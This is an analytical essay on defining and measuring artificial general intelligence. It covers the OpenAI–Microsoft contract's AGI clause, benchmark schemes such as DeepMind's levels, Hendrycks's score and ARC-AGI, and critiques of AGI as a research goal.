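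Most commentators concluded that the AGI clause was gone. *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026) says the companies ended it, because technology progress "under any reasonable logic includes AGI". Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, also considers it gone. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress the same way, but only "as far as I can tell", and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls it "an apparent reference" to the clause.

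The caution is justified, because neither company announced the clause's repeal. The April terms do not mention AGI or the panel. The clause almost certainly no longer affects the payments, and the exclusive rights that were to last until AGI have ended without it. But Microsoft's access to research methods was also due to end when the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement does not mention that access. The public terms are consistent with the full contract having dealt with it, but also with the panel having kept that one small role.

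### When each side would want AGI declared

OpenAI had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration would have ended the revenue share. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so if the reported 20 per cent applied to all of it, the payments came to more than $4 billion that year. Under the older terms, a declaration would also have freed OpenAI to sell its best system without Microsoft. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine, whom Willison quotes, imagined an extreme case in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and ends its relationship with them.

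OpenAI could benefit from the clause without declaring AGI. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, reports that people saw the power to declare AGI as a way to pressure Microsoft, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration based on one impressive model. She therefore counts the panel as a win for Microsoft.

OpenAI also had reasons to wait. It depended on Microsoft's data centres, and from 2019 it needed Microsoft's approval for any change to its structure. In 2025 it needed that approval before the end of the year to secure financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, so it was a bad time to provoke Microsoft. In 2024 Fortune suggested another motive, that talk of AGI might frighten people.

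Microsoft wanted AGI to be declared late or never. The October terms gave it one small reason to want a declaration, which would have lifted the limits on how much computing power it could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology. But those limits were well above what the leading models of the time required, so they were unlikely to matter soon.

These interests make the two chief executives' opinions of the term less reliable as evidence. In a February 2025 podcast quoted by The Decoder, Nadella dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He may well have been right, but such a claim from OpenAI would have hurt his company. Altman's remark in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term" is slightly better evidence, because his company had the power to declare AGI. The April terms removed much of this problem. When OpenAI's president, Greg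 Brockman, spoke about AGI in September 2026, no revenue payment depended on what he said.

### Judgement, profit or a panel

One advantage of leaving the decision to OpenAI's board was that a board can ask to see unreleased systems, whereas outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes. But the board's decision would have shown only what the directors believed, or were willing to say. OpenAI also stood to gain from the answer, which is a strong objection to the arrangement given Goldman's advice to look at an expert's interests.

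Profit is easier to check, at least once a company has earned it, because accountants don't need a theory of intelligence to measure it. But it is a poor measure of ability. If OpenAI gave away a system that outperformed every professional, it would make no money from it, and if a competitor released an equally good one, prices and profits would fall even though both systems were as capable as before. The $100 billion threshold made more sense as protection for investors, who had put up the money when success was very uncertain. Whether or not the figure had anything to do with general intelligence, it kept OpenAI from taking the technology away from them until it had something valuable enough to pay them in full.

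A panel could have examined a system's ability directly, and in principle its members would have had nothing to gain from the verdict. But the verdict would have depended on who was chosen. As with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a different mix of economists and computer scientists might have agreed on a different answer. The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake were still the ones deciding. That criticism is too strong if the panel was truly independent, but nobody outside the companies could tell whether it would be.

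All three methods also had to produce a single day on which AGI arrived. OpenAI had publicly abandoned the idea of a single arrival point in March 2025, when it described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". A contract can still handle gradual change if it uses a date that is easy to check. The law, for example, treats people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody matures overnight. The arrival of AGI is hard to check, and the companies ended up using calendar dates instead, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for the licence.

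Dates are much better for planning, and applying them requires no experts. But they cannot exclude AGI from a commercial licence whenever it appears, which was the term's purpose in the 2019 agreement. If OpenAI builds a system in 2031 that everyone accepts as AGI, Microsoft will have a licence to it under the April terms. The companies settled their dispute over how to recognise AGI largely by agreeing that less should depend on whether a system qualifies.

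## Attempts to make the term measurable

OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish the criteria their expert panel would have used to recognise AGI, but several groups of researchers have published their own. These are the best available answer to the complaint that the term is vague, because people who dislike a definition can still agree on whether a system meets it if the definition comes with a test. Aguilera Briones discusses three of the most cited attempts and points out that each measures something different. One compares a system's performance with people's across many tasks, one builds a psychological profile, and one measures how efficiently a system learns.

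### DeepMind's grid of levels

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI and helped define universal intelligence, returned to the problem at Google DeepMind. With Legg among the authors, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's Charter, and drew six principles from them:

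- A definition should concern what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or resemble a brain.
- It should cover both generality and performance.
- It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
- It should require only that a system could do the work, because laws or public opinion may keep a capable system out of use.
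- Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even when these are hard to grade automatically.
- A definition should mark stages along the way, as the car industry does for self-driving vehicles.

The resulting grid has two columns for generality and six rows for performance.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
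| 1: Emerging | An unskilled person, or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | Median of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

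Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, they judged the leading chatbots "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the chatbots "Emerging AGI" overall.

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, only fluent, literate adults count. A level 2 system, or "Competent AGI", would therefore have to translate as well as a typical translator, program as well as a typical programmer, and so on through a long list of skills, which no human can do. Morris and colleagues nevertheless think level 2 is the best match for what many earlier writers meant by AGI. They place OpenAI's definition at level 4.

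Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark for their grid. They left open which tasks count, whether any are compulsory, and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in his newsletter, Import AI (2023), that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy, others could point them to this paper and move on to larger questions. Without a benchmark, a regulator could not have used it that way. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* objects that two degrees of breadth are too few, but this matters less than the missing benchmark, because a grid with five degrees would also need a list of tasks.

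### Comparing a system with a sample of people

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, again including Morris and Legg, proposed a way to fill part of the gap. They start from ten mental faculties instead of an open-ended list of tasks. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

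Evaluators would test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen and a third party has checked. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty and present the ten results as a profile.

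The comparison group is much less demanding than the one in the 2023 grid. A system that answers legal questions better than most adults but worse than most lawyers would be above the median in one scheme and below it in the other. Even so, few people would do well on all ten faculties. If the faculties varied independently, the share of people above the median on every one would be

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000.

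The true share is larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Still, a machine that beat the median on all ten would have a better profile than most people in the sample.

So far this is a plan, which Burnell and colleagues illustrate with three invented systems. They say that good tests are largely missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also have to choose what to test, because a modern AI product consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. They would test the two together, since companies often don't disclose how the parts work and customers use the whole. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Another problem is that if a system looks up the answers online during a test of how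 well it remembers history, the test measures its ability to search instead.

### A score out of a hundred

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To turn this into a number, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and finding groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who combined two earlier models into the theory, is one of the co-authors.

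Hendrycks and his co-authors chose ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10 points. A system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
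| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks would be easy for a person. A grader might test storage by asking for the name of someone the system met yesterday. The grader might test retrieval by asking about Napoleon's South African campaign, which never happened, and checking whether the system makes up details.

The total more than doubled in two years, but at least a third of the gain came from adding the ability to process images and sound. Neither model could store new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by having a model reread very long documents each time, which takes a lot of computation and fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated context. They also see online search as a workaround for unreliable recall, whereas Burnell and colleagues would allow it in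 some tests if the human participants had it too. Both models are now out of date, so the 57 per cent score does not describe current models.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, and many university graduates would fall short. They make no claim about the economy, including how many jobs machines will take, and a system could score 100 per cent without being able to do physical work.

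### Weights and scoring rules

The equal weights are easy to criticise. Within the ten abilities, planning is worth one point, the same as drawing circles quickly with a mouse. The total also depends on how the list divides the mind. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces an earlier list by McGrew that counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had also merged them and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored about 61.

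Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities from the same list of 16 broad abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the total weight. A machine with perfect cognitive abilities and no body would score 100 per cent on the scheme used by Hendrycks and colleagues but 50 per cent on this one.

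Adding up the points is also a choice, because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A hypothetical system might score 95 out of 100 on eight abilities and 2 on the other two, perhaps because it retains nothing from one day to the next and cannot interpret images. A second might score 60 on all ten. The table compares them under four rules for combining scores. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and the harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of 1/score.

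| Rule | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 76.4 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 43.9 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 9.2 | 60 |
| Weakest ability | 2 | 60 |

If a contract defined AGI as a score of 70 or more, the uneven system would qualify under the average but not under the other three rules. The choice of rule also changes the ranking, since the uneven system is ahead under the average and behind under the other three.

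Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all four rules as members of one family:

score(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The average is the case p = 1. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at −1, and approaches the weakest score as p falls without limit. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 per cent and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total above.)

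Fourati's figures also depend on his own choices. A single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, but replacing the zero with a score of 1 per cent would raise it to about 39. He also finds it reassuring that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning test, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. But the scores are on different scales, so they could be close by coincidence.

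Still, Fourati is right that the average can mislead, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree. A system could score 90 even if it couldn't store any new long-term memories, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) goes further and sets a minimum for every family of abilities, judging each family by the system's worst result on any set of tests.

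Such strict rules make sense only if every ability on the list is essential. A profoundly deaf mathematician would score near zero on auditory processing, and therefore overall under the weakest-ability rule, yet nobody would doubt her general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers still have to show how much a weakness in each ability matters for practical work.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the complaint about weights by saying that equal weights favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. A better reply is that the weights don't affect what it takes to score 100. No ability can earn more than its 10 points, so a system reaches 100 only by getting full marks on everything, and it would then score 100 under every set of weights and all four scoring rules. The only choice that affects the verdict on AGI itself is which abilities go on the list. The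 weights and scoring rule still matter for statements such as "57 per cent of the way to AGI" and for anyone who sets a lower threshold.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC puzzles

Chollet's complaint that developers can buy skill with training data, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) retells, would apply to a scorecard of this sort even with perfect weights. His formula for efficiency at acquiring skills is, in simplified form, an average over many tasks of

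difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

Suppose two systems each start with 20 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at a task that is equally unfamiliar to both and has a difficulty of 12 units. The first needs 10 units of experience and the second needs 220. The first scores 12/(20 + 10), or 0.4, and the second scores 12/(20 + 220), or 0.05, so the first counts as eight times as intelligent on this task. Nobody can calculate the real quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do what is required, as Legg and Hutter did with their environments.

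To make the measure practical, Chollet published with it a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, designed to hold the bottom of the fraction constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule, such as filling every enclosed space with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. This takes no language or schooling, only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Every puzzle uses a different rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret. If all test-takers start with much the same knowledge and see the same few examples, differences in their scores should mostly reflect how well they generalise.

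People find the puzzles easy, but according to Aguilera Briones the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24 per cent of the secret set. This was good evidence that high scores on other benchmarks had overstated how well AI handled unfamiliar problems. It was weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense, because a developer can generate thousands of similar puzzles for a system to practise on, and the score does not measure how much practice it had.

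The third version, released in March 2026, is closer to the original definition. The system plays an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends partly on how many moves the system needs compared with people. There is still a problem of what to test. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

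### Human categories and changing tests

DeepMind's profile and the Hendrycks score both take their categories from research on people. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which abilities go together in humans, but the same abilities may not go together in a machine. A person who excels at mathematics very probably has a working long-term memory, whereas GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. A test that is a good sign of a broad ability in people may therefore not be one in a machine. Morris and colleagues had warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them.

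Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any test has to start with them. Burnell and colleagues agree about the starting point but expect their list to change. They note that AI systems already have abilities no person has, such as reading text directly without seeing or hearing it, and that some parts of human cognition may turn out not to matter for machines. They also criticize earlier schemes, including Hendrycks's, for lacking solid comparisons with human performance. These replies are good enough for a definition that means "as capable as a person", since it has to mention people somewhere, but they would not justify using the categories to explain how a machine works or to predict where it will fail.

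Tests also wear out. Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on its questions, and scores rise faster than ability does. The schemes deal with this in different ways, each of which has a cost:

- Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so graders can rephrase questions and use the best tests available at the time. The cost is that two graders may give the same system different scores.
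- Burnell and colleagues want secret questions, which outsiders cannot inspect for mistakes or bias.
- Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks. A system that passed one year might then fail the next.
- ARC Prize brings out a harder version when systems master the old one, which critics can describe as moving the goalposts.

A fixed test gives an exact answer, but that answer becomes less useful as developers prepare for the test. Changing the test repeatedly makes it harder to prepare for, though someone then has to decide whether each change is fair.

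### Agreeing the criteria in advance

That decision is part of what Aguilera Briones (2026) tries to regulate. The proposal is a procedure for judging definitions of AGI before anyone uses them to judge machines. Users of the procedure rate a definition low, partial or high on five questions:

- Could competent judges apply it and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth across different fields that nobody can adjust after seeing how a system performs?
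- Is it clear about whether the system must set its own goals?
- Does it specify whom or what the system has to match?
- Do changes to the rules leave earlier results intelligible and apply only to future cases?

They then record who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the verdict, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones does not combine the ratings into one score, because a total would hide the disagreements the procedure is meant to expose.

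OpenAI's Charter definition gets "partial" on all five questions. For example, it uses human workers as the comparison but doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be or how much it can cost. The popular argument that AI has arrived because it beats people at many tasks gets "low" for breadth, autonomy and comparison group, since whoever makes the claim can choose both the tasks and the people.

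The published terms of the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft left several of the second set of questions unanswered, which shows why those questions are useful. DeepMind's schemes do better because the company published them, and Burnell and colleagues ask for independent checks of both the tasks and the results. But DeepMind is also trying to build AGI, so Goldman's advice to consider an expert's interests applies to its definitions.

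Aguilera Briones has shown that one person can carry out the procedure, but not that two people would reach the same ratings. The procedure also depends on the parties accepting a definition beforehand, and a company that expects to fail it has no reason to do so unless a law or a contract partner insists. The questions suit one purpose, settling public claims, and Aguilera Briones accepts that people who want the term for forecasting or for early warning of danger would weigh them differently. For example, some false alarms are tolerable in an early warning but not in a verdict that ends a company's contractual rights.

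### Whether the schemes need the word

Most of these measurements would work as well without the term AGI. DeepMind could remove it from its grid and call the chatbots of 2023 "general, level 1". That might be an improvement, because under the present labels a company could have advertised its chatbot as a kind of AGI when it was no better than an unskilled person at most tasks. The cognitive profile needs the term even less, because a hospital choosing a system could see from the profile that the system's memory was poor.

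Chollet's puzzles are the clearest example of a test that doesn't depend on the term "AGI". He designed them to measure intelligence and published them in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. "AGI" was added to the name only in 2024, and this didn't change what the puzzles tested.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the term most, because they score AI systems as a percentage of AGI. Yet they list other kinds of AI that could matter to governments and might arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can attack power grids or design a pandemic virus. A government worried about either danger would learn more by testing for it directly than by asking for an AGI score.

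The term does help explain why anyone would measure all these abilities together. Developers have commercial reasons to test programming and customer service, but few to measure rhythm, long-term memory and social understanding together. The aim of matching the whole range of human ability gives them a reason, and it draws attention to weaknesses that commercial benchmarks can miss. Anyone who wants to announce that AGI has arrived also needs the term, but the schemes are less helpful for that purpose. Morris and colleagues did not set a pass mark, Burnell and colleagues describe profiles without saying which of them would be enough, and Chollet's formula has no threshold. Only Hendrycks and colleagues name a figure, and many well-educated adults would not reach it.

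## The 2025 case against AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors argue that AGI is a bad guiding goal for the field. They wrote the paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the venues where AI Impacts finds its experts. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse. They deliberately don't define AGI, since one of their complaints is that people disagree so much about what it means.

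The group formed in the spring of 2023, when the computer scientist Talia Ringer invited many people to think about AGI together and write a critique. Blili-Hamelin told this story to Hendrix (2025) in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, an interview with three of the authors. Blili-Hamelin came to the subject after comparing criticisms of human intelligence research with criticisms of AI testing and finding that both reached the same conclusions. The final authors included people at Google and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as academics from several countries. They did not all agree, and Blili-Hamelin was surprised to find many accounts of AGI "incredibly thoughtful".

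### The six traps

The first trap is the illusion of consensus. People who use the same term assume they share a goal, so they never discuss which goal they ought to have. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, gives an example from a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They first described AGI as a machine that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. By the end, they were describing it as systems that replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio points out could describe a calculator.

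This trap depends heavily on the term "AGI". When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, Aguilera Briones notes, people mostly agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether to call it general intelligence. But another broad term would cause the same trouble, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention similar disagreements over "human-level AI", "strong AI" and "superintelligence". They write in their conference slides that "contested ideas aren't a problem, unless people ignore these tensions". They also credit Morris and colleagues at DeepMind with discussing the disagreements openly, so researchers can evidently use the term without falling into the trap.

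Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe three problems under "supercharging bad science". Researchers measure something easy and name it after a human faculty. One team, for example, offered a model's ability to link objects with a more general visual context as evidence of "imagination". Researchers also confuse testing whether a thing works, which is engineering, with testing whether it works for the reason they expected, which is science. Salvaggio remarks that a bridge that bears weight doesn't prove that bridges understand gravity. Finally, researchers present exploratory work as if it had confirmed a prediction. A team might run twenty tests and report the three its model passed as the ones that mattered.

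Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in this part of the paper "exists independently of AGI", so replacing the term would not solve any of them. The claim is only that a vague goal makes them worse. That is plausible, because researchers can present almost any result as a step towards AGI, but far fewer as steps towards a specific goal such as translating Swahili contracts.

The third trap, presuming value-neutrality, means treating a goal as purely technical when choosing it involves moral or political judgement. The example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which reduces intelligence to a formula without discussing what society should want from it. This criticism is only partly fair, because someone can measure a quantity without claiming that more of it is better, as doctors do with blood pressure. The problem arises when people treat a higher score as good in itself.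 The word "intelligence" encourages this because it is a compliment, so dropping "artificial general" would not help. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that people rarely examine the assumption that general intelligence is extraordinarily valuable, and that its value is not established on evolutionary timescales.

A goal lottery occurs when a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives instead of its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' examples include OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, the pursuit of top benchmark scores, and the decades in which researchers neglected neural networks while industry bet on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The last example shows how much harm a research fashion can do, but the fashion in that case was not AGI. Goertzel recalled that researchers who wanted general intelligence were themselves unfashionable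 around 2000.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that Chollet's ARC puzzles do more good than harm, because media attention turned them into another score to compete on. The term "AGI" may have contributed to that attention, since it was added to the puzzles' name in 2024. But AI systems were also getting much better at the puzzles around then, which would have attracted attention under any name.

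"Generality debt" is modelled on technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now and create more later. Developers building a tool for everything can put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data, and success on data unlike the training data. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who works at Hugging Face, told Hendrix that developers train a model on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction and pictures of cats, then call the mixture general without examining it. As a result, she said, they can't reasonably predict what the system will do.

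This problem comes from building general systems, so it would remain if everyone said "general-purpose AI" instead. Postponing decisions can also be an advantage. The makers of early personal computers didn't have to foresee every use, because buyers and programmers found their own. But a hospital that buys a general system still has to do the postponed work of testing it on its own patients' records.

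The last trap, normalized exclusion, is giving little say in AI's goals to the people it affects, to specialists in other disciplines and to institutions without large computers. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite software that mistook Black people for gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after it became known. They also cite the reported $100 billion profit threshold in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Salvaggio adds that labour unions have contributed little to discussions of AGI, although most people agree that it is meant to transform labour.

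The recognition software was narrow AI, so it is evidence that exclusion causes harm, but not that the goal of AGI contributes to it. Computing costs would also keep most universities out, whatever companies called their goal. Margaret Mitchell suggested to Hendrix that the idea of generality could make exclusion worse, because developers who expect one system to handle both medicine and mathematics see less need to consult doctors or mathematicians.

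### Whether the evidence is causal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support their case with examples and other people's studies. These are good evidence that AI research has the six problems. The paper's main claim is that pursuing AGI makes those problems worse, and the evidence for that is much weaker because the paper doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't.

Someone could make such a comparison by collecting papers that use similar methods, separating those that present their results as progress towards AGI, and checking which group makes more claims that later fail. But even a large difference might only mean that careless researchers are more likely to use the term. It would be more convincing to run an experiment in which reviewers are randomly given one of two versions of the same paper, only one of which mentions AGI. Any difference in how much evidence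 they demanded would then be an effect of the word.

Without evidence like this, the claim remains a reasonable hypothesis. It is most convincing for the illusion of consensus, because the word itself can create that illusion, and least convincing for exclusion, because money explains much of it.

### What the authors recommend instead

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. The first is specificity, which means researchers should say exactly what they are trying to achieve, so that others can judge whether the goal is worthwhile and whether it has been met. The second is pluralism, or having many goals and many ways of reaching them. This could mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. The third is to choose goals with a wider group of people, such as users, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data.

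If the field still wants one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI could adopt it without changing anything, since its mission is already to make AGI benefit all of humanity. The group replies that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods exist, but they work for particular technologies and particular needs, so researchers would have to rely on specific goals, and the overarching one would add little.

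They also consider the view that AGI needs only a better definition. They admit that they "cannot rule out" a version of the goal that avoids the traps, but they doubt it for two reasons. First, people usually want AGI as a north star because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with pluralism. Second, the word carries so many cultural associations that it encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. The first reason is weaker, because a field can pursue AGI as one goal among several, and most researchers in AAAI's 2025 survey did not put it first. But careful definitions don't control how people use the word, and advertisers could misuse even the labels in DeepMind's grid.

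No point-by-point rebuttal is well known. Later papers tend to agree with the critique about the problem but disagree about the solution. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) builds on the critique, arguing that hype about AGI is so entrenched partly because nobody has settled what AGI would be used for. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) agrees that the dispute over definitions is about values, but keeps AGI as a goal and redefines it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes its argument as "not anti-AGI; it is anti-shortcut", saying that researchers should first develop the abilities any AGI would depend on.

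### Defining "everything"

Other critics think the goal is incoherent as well as unhelpful. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Julian Togelius (2025) argues that no machine can do everything if "everything" means solving every possible problem. If it means the kinds of thinking people are good at, someone has to decide whether falling in love, tying shoelaces and making a carbonara count.

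Togelius, who had recently published a short book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, then gives the best definition he can think of. An AGI would do about 90 per cent of economically important non-physical tasks as quickly, cheaply and well as an average professional. He rejects this too, because the list of important tasks keeps changing. For example, nobody needs monks to copy books by hand any more. He says that, taken literally, the definition means civilisation has reached AGI several times.

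That conclusion is hasty, because the printing press took over one task and the definition requires a single system that can do nearly all of them. Togelius's point about change is still sound. If the list includes all future work, nobody can test the claim, just as nobody in the first century could have asked whether a carpenter would make a good software engineer. If the list contains only the tasks of January 2025, people can test the claim, but he finds such a short-lived definition disappointing for so famous a concept. Statisticians accept a similar compromise when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. A list fixed to one date would make a good forecasting question, but few people would choose it as the goal of a science.

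He advises always replacing "AGI" with something more precise, which resembles the ICML paper's first recommendation. He warns that doing so may change the argument, often by narrowing it.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Togelius bases his claim that no machine can solve every problem on the No Free Lunch theorem. The theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, is that all methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A related result covers learning from examples. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, also relies on the theorem.

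A small example shows why. Suppose a forecaster sees whether each of two days was sunny (S) or rainy (R) and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. One forecaster always predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another always predicts the opposite.

| Sequence | "Same as the second day" | "Opposite of the second day" |
|---|---|---|
| SSS | Right | Wrong |
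| SSR | Wrong | Right |
| SRS | Wrong | Right |
| SRR | Right | Wrong |
| RSS | Right | Wrong |
| RSR | Wrong | Right |
| RRS | Wrong | Right |
| RRR | Right | Wrong |

Both are right in four of the eight sequences. No other rule could do better, because whatever the first two days were, the third is sunny in one sequence and rainy in the other, and any prediction is right in only one of them.

The result holds because the average gives every sequence the same weight. Real weather tends to persist. If the four sequences in which the third day resembles the second each have a probability of 0.2, and the other four each have 0.05, the first forecaster is right with probability

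4 × 0.2 = 0.8

and the second with probability 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The theorem is still true, but it no longer describes the forecasters' situation. In the same way, the world poses only some of all possible problems, and those it poses have patterns. Legg and Hutter built a similar assumption into their measure when they gave simple environments more weight.

The theorem also gives no special support to narrow AI. A spam filter works only if tomorrow's spam resembles today's, and averaged over every possible future, it would do no better than chance. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that gains in performance require assumptions about the target problems. A general system needs assumptions that hold across many fields, and the theorem doesn't establish whether such assumptions exist.

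Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument, about resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But this assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose that learning a trade takes 10 units of training, 8 of which go on things that every trade needs, such as reading and arithmetic. Ten specialists would need 100 units between them, while one generalist could learn all ten trades with

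8 + 10 × 2 = 28.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training a system on one task can make it better at others with a common structure, but point out that it can also make the system worse at other tasks. How much of each happens is an empirical question. Their best example of specialization is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress by concentrating on the shapes of proteins. They conclude that tasks as different as predicting protein structures and folding laundry should be left to separate AI systems.

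As the 2025 case against AGI claims, a specialized system would probably beat a general one with the same resources at the specialist's own task. But most definitions of AGI require a machine to match people, not to beat every specialized machine. For example, it wouldn't have to beat a specialized system at predicting protein shapes, because people are very bad at this without computers.

### How general people are

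Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and that we can't see our own blind spots. They say that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess, because it is not hard to write a program that plays far better.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied on social media that this argument conflated general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny part of what is possible.

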